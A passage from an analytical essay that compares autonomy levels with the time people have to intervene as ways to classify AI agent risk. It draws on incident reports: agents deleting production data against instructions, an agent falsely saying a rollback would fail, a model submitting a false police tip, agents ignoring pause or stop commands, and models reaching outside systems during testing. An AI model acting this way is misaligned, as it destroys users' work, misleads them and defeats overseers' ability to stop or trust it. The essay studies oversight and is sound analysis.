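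Slower deletions don't necessarily get caught. In *Claude deleted my one week work!*, an undated post on a Google developer forum, Saw_Moe quotes an agent's admission that a command had deleted all the source code for a web application. The agent, which gave the only account of what happened, said the command had been running for more than 16 minutes. Someone might have had time to save some of the files, but the command could also have deleted the files at the start and then hung.

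### Wrong information about what can be recovered

An agent's account can be wrong about what people most need to know. One example is the July 2025 database deletion described in the first section, which happened on the coding platform Replit. Fortune (2025) reported that the user, Lemkin, had told the agent not to proceed without approval. The agent later said that months of work had been destroyed "in seconds". It also told Lemkin at first that rolling back the database would not work, which proved wrong.

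If Lemkin had believed the agent and started rebuilding by hand, recovery would have taken months instead of the time needed for a restoration. At PocketOS, Railway's own screens gave the same false impression that the backups were gone. The crew at Three Mile Island trusted a misleading light and missed an open valve. With deleted data, the danger is that people will give up on a recovery that is still possible, or overwrite the evidence while trying something else.

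These errors are also a reason for caution about the 0.8 per cent of actions that Claude classed as irreversible in Anthropic's study. The PocketOS agent, which also ran on a Claude model, wrote afterwards that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment.

### A false tip and an open test environment

Some of the longest delays follow very small actions. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks and carry them out on randomly selected web pages. One page belonged to the Philadelphia police. Anderson's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model filled in a form suggesting that it might have information about an unsolved murder.

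Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. Correcting the mistake took only a short message, so almost all of the delay came from nobody noticing it. The tip was marked as spam and seems to have done little harm, but a detective who took it seriously could have wasted days on it or contacted the victim's family.

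Anderson also describes a case in which the model was supposed to stop before submitting forms on a government website but submitted them anyway. An agent can carry on after being told to pause, so the instruction does not guarantee a halt.

In another case, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that some of its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security testing. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Either company could presumably have ended the access by disconnecting the environment, but anyone who believed it was already isolated would have had little reason to monitor its outgoing traffic.

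### The cases side by side

The table lists these incidents with the coding and purchasing agents from the first section and the trading programs from the previous one. The autonomy levels are estimates on Feng, McDonald and Zhang's scale, where the user is an approver at level 4 and an observer at level 5.

| Case | Autonomy level | Time to irreversibility | Notice delay | Time required | Harm |
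|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent on a branch | 4 | No deadline before the work goes live | Until the review | Minutes | A rejected change |
| Purchasing agent | 4 if a person approves the payment, otherwise 5 | Until the fourth step | Possibly days | Unknown | One wrong payment |
| PocketOS | 4 on paper, 5 in practice | 9 seconds by the rules, about 3 days or more in fact | Under 10 minutes | About 3 days | A weekend without recent bookings |
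| 48,218 files | 3 or 4, settings unknown | Almost none for each file | At least 103 seconds | Unknown | Files and their history lost |
| Replit | 4 on paper, 5 in practice | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Database lost, then restored |
| False police tip | 5 | Unknown | Up to 81 days | Minutes | Apparently little |
| Intrusions during testing | 5 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unauthorised access to outside systems |
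| Selling program, 2010 | 5 | Almost none for each trade | Unknown | Unknown | Futures price fell 5.1%, then mostly recovered |
| Knight's router | 5 | Almost none for each trade | Very short after the opening | Most of 45 minutes | Over $460 million |
| Citigroup's algorithm | 4 | Almost none for each sale, hours for the rest of the order | About 10 minutes | 3.5 minutes | $48 million |

Autonomy level doesn't separate these cases very well. Almost all of them are at level 4 or 5, but the harm ranges from a rejected change to a $460 million loss. The scale might work better on a wider range of systems, since a level 1 chatbot could not have caused any of these accidents.

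The two rankings can be compared in pairs. For each pair, the next table shows which case each method would put in the higher risk class and which did more harm:

| Pair | Higher by autonomy | Higher by time | More harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent on a branch, purchasing agent | Coding agent, if autonomy means independent work | Purchasing agent | Purchasing agent |
| Coding agent on a branch, Citigroup's algorithm | Coding agent, if autonomy means independent work | Citigroup | Citigroup |
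| Coding agent on a branch, 48,218 files | About equal | 48,218 files | 48,218 files |
| PocketOS, 48,218 files | PocketOS | Equal beforehand, 48,218 files in hindsight | Debatable |
| False police tip, Citigroup's algorithm | False tip | Probably the false tip | Citigroup |

Classifying by time works better in the first three pairs, but they all involve the same hypothetical coding agent, so they count as one observation. It is still useful because the agent that deleted 48,218 files was doing similar work. The main difference was that it could reach the only copy.

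How the purchasing agent ranks against the coding agent depends on the autonomy scale. The coding agent ranks higher on a scale that measures independent work. But if nobody approves the payment, a scale based on the user's role puts the purchasing agent at level 5 and the coding agent at level 4, which matches their ranking by time available for intervention. People who favour autonomy levels could fairly say they meant this second scale.

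Whether PocketOS or the developer suffered more is a matter of judgement. The developer apparently lost the files for good. PocketOS got its data back, but many small businesses spent a weekend without it.

Both methods rank the last pair in the wrong order. The false tip ranks high on autonomy because nobody approved it, and high on time because nobody noticed it for weeks. Yet it did far less damage than a trade that a person had approved and then stopped within 15 minutes. Only severity ranks the two correctly, which is consistent with the earlier argument that a time-based scheme has to include severity.

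### Hindsight and approval

The time-based ranking has an unfair advantage in a comparison like this. People know the Replit deletion was reversible because somebody reversed it, so the time to irreversibility is partly based on the outcome. A fair test would use only what a careful person could have found out beforehand.

On that basis, classifying by the time available for intervention still works reasonably well. Railway's documentation warned that the command would delete a volume permanently, and the developer could have checked whether another machine held a current copy. Both agents would have been placed in a high-risk class before anything went wrong. The false tip is harder to classify because no one could have looked up how soon a detective would read it.

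Autonomy is more useful for explaining what caused these accidents than for ranking them. At PocketOS and Replit, the agents did things nobody had asked for. If a person had needed to approve each command, the deletions might never have happened, and the speed of the commands would not have mattered.

One weakness of this argument is that both agents already had instructions to ask first. Crane says that PocketOS's own rules and Cursor's both forbade destructive actions that nobody had requested, but that such rules are only advisory. The level of autonomy that matters is therefore the one the software enforces. Crane wants confirmations that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message to a person's phone.

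Approval also helps only if the approver can see what they are approving. The command at PocketOS identified the volume by a string of letters and numbers, with nothing to show that it held live data, so a hurried engineer could easily have clicked "yes". Somebody reviewing the script that cleared the mirror would have had to know about the 614 junctions and what the script would do when it reached one. Claude Code asks for approval by default, so the developer may have approved the script.

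The PocketOS case suggests that limiting an agent's permissions is a further safeguard, which neither classification measures. The company had created its token to manage web addresses, but the token also allowed the agent to delete databases. Crane says that Railway offered no way to restrict it. Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed but that Railway hadn't made the option obvious. Either way, if the agent had lacked permission to delete a volume, no approver or 48-hour window would have been needed to prevent the loss.

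### Why these incidents are not a fair sample

Journalists report accidents that are fast, costly or strange. They will cover "48,000 files in 103 seconds" but not an invoice that an agent misfiled and a clerk moved back. Failures that people catch in time mostly go unreported, so a collection of incidents will contain many short deadlines for intervention whether or not short deadlines are dangerous.

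The missing successes also make it impossible to calculate failure rates. Suppose agents make 1,000 mistakes that leave people three times as long as they need, and 50 that leave them half as long. Using the earlier nuclear figures, which include a 5 per cent chance of error even with ample time, people would fail to correct about 50 of the 1,000 and nearly all of the 50. Someone who counted only the failures would conclude that the two kinds of mistake were equally dangerous, although one with the short deadline was about twenty times as likely to end in harm.

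The cases are also too alike. Three of the agents deleted data, and most of them ran on Claude. This is weak evidence about whether Claude is riskier than other models, because nobody has published how many commands each model carries out without trouble. Almost none of the cases come from purchasing, medicine or public administration, where mistakes may be harder to undo than mistakes in code.

The first-hand accounts may be biased, because Crane wrote in anger at two suppliers and Abdelwahab wrote for one of them. They agree about the command and the missing grace period, so those facts are fairly secure. The developer who lost the files is the only person who witnessed the loss.

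Incident databases can preserve an early version of events. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry with an AI-written summary, lists "significant data loss" and attributes the harm to the agent's autonomous decision. The entry is dated 27 April. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reported that Crane announced the data's recovery that same day. A researcher who counted such entries could record the loss as permanent, although it lasted three days.

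## Whether the time available can be measured and kept

A company has to classify an agent before the agent goes wrong, so a class based on time depends on an estimate that must stay roughly right afterwards. Nuclear engineers can make such estimates and keep relying on them because most of their deadlines depend on physics. If a reactor that has shut down still gives off 30 megawatts of heat, it can boil away about 13 kilograms of water a second, so 100 tonnes of water lasts about two hours. The energy needed to boil a tonne of water doesn't change, although a crew can shorten the time available by cutting the water supply, as happened at Three Mile Island.

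For an AI agent, the time available depends mostly on decisions that people make and can change:

| What it depends on | Example | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | An agent that can delete the backups as well as the data leaves nothing to restore | Whoever issues its access keys |
| Backups | Keeping deleted records for 7 days instead of 30 removes 23 days | The company or its hosting service |
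| Other parties | A supplier may cancel an order before dispatch but not after | The supplier |
| Who is awake | Staff who work nine to five on weekdays cover 40 of the week's 168 hours | The company's managers |

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines 695 reported incidents and concludes that what people can see, stop and undo depends on how a company sets up an agent as well as on the model. In one incident, Google's Antigravity agent tried to clear one project's cache but wiped a whole drive, using a command that skips the recycle bin. In another, an agent exploring a gym's booking system took a stranger off a waiting list and could not restore their place. The time available to intervene, measured in one deployment, therefore doesn't carry over to another, even if both use the same model.

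### Measuring the times with drills

A company could measure its own times in four steps. Software teams already do much of this for ordinary failures:

| Step | Established practice | Proposal for agents |
|---|---|---|
| List the irreversible actions the agent can reach | Keep inventories of systems and access rights | Record how long each action stays reversible |
| Plant harmless faults | Shut down servers or cut connections on purpose | Plant wrong actions that look like the agent's normal work |
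| Time noticing, stopping and restoring separately | Record how long teams take to detect a failure and restore service | Time how long people take to stop an agent that is still acting |
| Report the whole spread of times | Track the slowest responses of software | Use the slowest human responses to set a risk class |

Nannini and colleagues argue that the basic task for an agent's provider under EU law is to make a full inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. The same inventory can be used to assess the time available for human intervention, but it should then start from what the agent's access allows, not from what its job requires. Wang and colleagues describe how Amazon's Kiro agent, assigned to fix a bug in December 2025, inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed the usual two-person sign-off and took a service in mainland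 China offline for about 13 hours. A list of what a bug fix requires would not have included that action. An agent that writes its own code can also do more than anyone can list, so it is more practical to list what it can affect, such as each database it can write to and each account it can pay from.

For the planted fault, the company with the customer database could create fifty fictional customers and have someone use the agent's access to delete them one afternoon, with only one manager knowing when. Netflix became known for testing recovery in a similar way, with software that shuts down its live servers at random. But a server crash usually sets off an alarm, whereas the agent is supposed to delete accounts, so a company that practises only with crashes will underestimate its notice delay.

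Noticing, stopping and restoring need to be timed separately because each can fail on its own. Wang and colleagues report that an alignment director at Meta watched an OpenClaw agent start deleting her inbox. She noticed at once, but the stop commands she sent from her phone had no effect, and the agent had deleted more than 200 emails by the time she reached her computer. A drill could have shown her beforehand that she couldn't stop the agent from her phone.

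Restoration time depends on what people decide to restore. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) gives the example of a computer that malware has added to a network of attacking machines. Someone could disconnect it and kill the harmful process in moments, or take longer to wipe the disk, reinstall everything, replace every password and check the rest of the network. A company that times only the quick fix will underestimate the restoration time if it needs the thorough one.

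*AIR* (2026), a system that handles agents' incidents automatically, shows that the stages of a response can be timed separately, at least for software. Its developers measured how long the system took to decide that an incident had occurred, to contain and repair the damage, and to write a rule against a repeat. Checking for incidents took a small fraction of the agent's running time, but repair typically took about as long as the agent's own work. People would add delays at each stage.

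### Why an average is not enough

Suppose ten drills take 6, 7, 8, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 14 and 95 minutes from start to finish, and the harm becomes permanent after 20 minutes. One drill failed, perhaps because it fell on a Sunday, but the median (9.5 minutes) and the mean (18 minutes) are both under the limit and don't show the failure. The company should report all ten times and find out what happened in the slow drill.

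Drills can't easily show that failure is rare. If people fail with probability p, the chance that n drills all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that p is below 5 per cent, a company needs 59 successes in a row, and for 1 per cent it needs 299. Few companies will run 299 drills, so most will have to estimate how often rare failures happen from models like the NRC's, which adds uncertainty. People who have been through several drills are also likely to respond faster than people facing their first real fault.

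Drills with a single planted fault may also be too easy, because an agent's real errors seem to come in clusters. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026), a model that took account of coding agents' recent errors predicted later ones better than a model that did not, and the same was true in a second dataset of 950 task runs. The analysis is exploratory, and the researchers' labels for errors are provisional. If the pattern holds, an engineer who notices one wrong action will often find several, and will need more time than in a drill with one fault. Yan and colleagues also note that slow detection lets errors accumulate before anyone takes over, although their own model assumes that supervisors see each error promptly.

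### Ten thousand approvals a day

Approval takes time too, and the amount depends on how many requests people receive. Four reviewers on eight-hour shifts facing 10,000 requests a day have

4 × 8 × 3,600 ÷ 10,000 = 11.5 seconds

for each, if they never take a break. When the agent made only 1,000 requests a day, they had almost two minutes. The agent's autonomy level is the same in both cases, because a person still approves every action.

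If a proper review takes two minutes, the four can handle 960 requests a day, and the company would need 42 reviewers for all 10,000. Even that would be too few in practice, since requests arrive unevenly. For one reviewer, with random arrivals and widely varying review times, a standard result gives

average wait = review time × u ÷ (1 − u)

where u is the share of the day the reviewer is busy. With two-minute reviews, a request waits 8 minutes on average when the reviewer is busy 80 per cent of the time, and 38 minutes at 95 per cent. If the agent has already acted and the review is a check afterwards, this wait adds to the notice delay.

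Reviewing only irreversible requests would help much more than hiring more reviewers. Anthropic found that 0.8 per cent of its customers' tool calls were irreversible. At that rate, there would be 80 irreversible requests a day, and the four reviewers could spend 24 minutes on each. The requests would have to be sorted correctly, though, and the software may classify an irreversible deletion as reversible.

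### Targeting in the Iran war

The clearest real case of people supervising decisions at high volume is military. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, describes the software that US forces used in the 2026 war with Iran. Maven combines intelligence from many sources and marks possible targets. An operator can pick one, compare the available weapons and order the strike without leaving the program. According to CSIS, Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, ten times what was possible before.

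That is one target every 86 seconds. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* puts the total at more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about one every four minutes. It also reports that the head of US Central Command said AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. In Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former officials say the people behind these systems may be unable to keep up.

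Nobody can undo a strike, so almost all the useful time comes before it. But the pace of strikes doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target, because many people can work at once and planners may have approved some targets long before the war. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched one from the Iraq war that had more than 2,000. If 20 people working twelve-hour shifts had handled 1,000 targets in a day, each target would have had about 14 minutes of one person's time. This is only an illustration, because the public accounts don't give the number of reviewers in the Iran war or the length of any review. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that the Pentagon and Palantir, which makes the software, declined to comment on how Maven had performed.

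Faster targeting could leave more time for judgement. Drew Cukor, who founded the Maven project, said that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. If software collects the data, analysts could review each target for longer than before. That depends on whether commanders use the time saved to check each target more carefully or to strike more targets.

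One strike on the first day hit a primary school in Minab. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* puts the deaths at more than 170, most of them students, while EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a UN mission's figure of 157. EconoTimes also cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said he believed that a person made the final decision, but the Pentagon had not published its inquiry. Even if he is right, it is unknown how long that person had to decide. Al-Monitor cites reports that the building had once belonged to a military complex. If the reviewers' information was out of date, more time to review it might not have prevented the strike.

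### What changes after classification

A faster model can shorten the time available for intervention even if the agent's job stays the same. In early 2026, Anthropic offered a mode that made one of its models produce output 2.5 times as fast, and its coding agent can split work among several subagents. Ten subagents at that speed could do up to 25 times as much in an hour. If a storage service keeps the last 100 versions of a file, the original remains recoverable for 50 hours at 2 edits an hour, but for only 2 hours at 50 edits an hour. A company that measured 50 hours before upgrading its model would still have that figure in its records.

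New tools add irreversible actions, and old permissions can remain in place when they are no longer needed. Wang and colleagues found 44 incidents in which authority granted for one purpose spread to others. A company should therefore measure the time available again whenever it changes the model, the tools, the permissions, the backup rules, the staffing or the volume of work. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the AI Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in untraceable ways while it is running.

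As AI agents improve, people can also become slower to intervene. Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's coding agent doubled its success rate on the company's hardest internal tasks, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This is good for productivity but gives people less practice at intervening, which is how Bainbridge's operators lost their skills.

Automated monitors increase the time available by shortening the notice delay. In the example of the deleted customer accounts, the notice delay was 60 minutes and the time margin was about 1.4. A monitor that alerted the engineer after one minute would raise the time available from 180 to 239 minutes and the margin to about 1.8. The gain lasts only as long as the monitor detects what goes wrong and the engineer still reads its alerts.

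Some harms have no first sign for a monitor to catch. Suppose an agent that should refuse 10 per cent of loan applications starts refusing 12 per cent. No single refusal looks wrong. With the usual 5 per cent threshold for a false alarm, an analyst needs about 1,500 decisions for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change. At 50 decisions a day, that takes a month, by which time the agent has wrongly refused about 30 people. The slower oversight that Gaube and colleagues describe can protect later applicants, but the notice delay for these 30 is up to a month, and some may have lost the house they wanted to buy.

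### Time that exists only on paper

If a lower risk class depends on having time to intervene, companies have a reason to overstate that time. For example, a company might hold every payment for 24 hours and report that as time to intervene, even though no one looks at the payments before the software releases them.

An auditor can't tell from the approval record alone whether reviewers catch wrong payments, because a reviewer who approves 99.9 per cent of payments may have a very accurate agent. The auditor can test this by adding fake wrong payments to the queue. If staff catch 2 out of 20, the review delay protects against roughly a tenth of such mistakes, however long it lasts.

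A company can also count an undo function it has never tested. Its backups may be incomplete, or the only person who can restore them may have left. A stop button may work in a demonstration but not while the agent is busy. Wang and colleagues describe an Australian telecoms company whose software kept sending technicians out by mistake while staff tried to stop it. A sensible rule would count only time that a company has shown it can use. The auditor, not the company, should choose the fault and date for any drill, since staff who know it is coming will be watching for it.

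### What rules could require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They must be able to override the system's output and stop the system safely, and the safeguards must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. The article sets no minimum time for people to intervene, so a developer could install a working stop button that nobody could reach before the harm became permanent. A regulator would then have to argue that the oversight wasn't effective.

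According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules will extend on 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, eight months after they take effect for listed uses. Technical standards are supposed to fill in the details, and a company that follows them is presumed to comply. But the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 the EU had published only one of the standards, on quality management, and the one on human oversight was still in development.

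Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, doubt that the EU AI Act suits agents. They argue that it assumes a system's risks stay fairly stable after release, and that its oversight duties fit poorly with systems meant to run unattended. Many agents also fall outside the high-risk category, so Article 14 would not apply to them.

Anthropic advises against requiring approval of every action. This conflicts with Article 14 less than it may seem, because the article doesn't generally require such approval either. Anthropic argues that mandatory approvals would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and the 11.5-second calculation supports this. But Anthropic sells agents and benefits from lighter rules. It also bases its advice largely on coding, where people can test the work before releasing it. It acknowledges that checking an agent in law, medicine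 or finance may take much more effort.

Neither Article 14 nor Anthropic's advice specifies how a company would prove that its staff can intervene in time. A regulator could require evidence for each serious irreversible action, for example that staff intervened before the deadline in at least 95 per cent of unannounced drills. A company that couldn't show this would have to treat the time available as zero, and either add a delay, remove the permission for that action or require careful approval. Small companies would struggle to run enough drills, so a regulator might accept fewer where the possible harm is modest.

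Inspectors could also check the controls, which is cheaper. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, argues that people should be able to start an intervention easily, quickly and reliably, and to revise it afterwards. He expects people to run too many automated processes to watch each one, so he wants the controls to show them selected information and suggest actions. He also wants the system to be able to resume after an intervention, because people may hesitate to press a button that stops it permanently.

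### The reply that autonomy is easier to audit

Defenders of autonomy levels can fairly point out that measuring the time available for intervention takes a lot of work. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes scoring an agent's autonomy from the code that runs it, without running the agent. An auditor could do this before release without planting faults or making staff stay awake for tests, and the company would find it harder to skew the result in its favor.

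The autonomy level may also reveal something about time. Wang and colleagues classed 453 of their incidents as low autonomy, meaning that a person took part in each step, and 242 as high. One incident could involve several kinds of failure:

| What went wrong | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed the error before it had further effects | 114 | 38 |
| People saw the problem but had no real chance to stop it | 6 | 54 |
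| An attempt to stop the system or hand over control failed | 25 | 17 |
| Nobody could repair the harm properly | 22 | 20 |

People had no real chance to stop the action in 22 per cent of the high-autonomy incidents, compared with 1 per cent of the others. This is some of the best evidence that autonomy can serve as a rough guide to the time available to intervene, but it is weaker than it looks because the researchers defined high autonomy partly by the absence of people between steps, and most of the high-autonomy incidents are more recent. Wang and colleagues also warn that the counts reflect what the press reported, not how often each failure happens. Undetected errors were more common in low-autonomy incidents (25 per cent) than in high-autonomy ones (16 per cent).

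The incident databases can't settle the matter because, as Wang and colleagues point out, neither of the two they used records the autonomy level, whether a person had a chance to approve the action, or whether anyone could undo it.

A score based on code also has limits. Anthropic says that autonomy results from how the model, the user and the product work together, and that tests before release can't fully capture it. The code shows what an agent may do without asking, which may be enough for a safety rule, but it usually won't show how long a hosting service such as Railway keeps deleted data.
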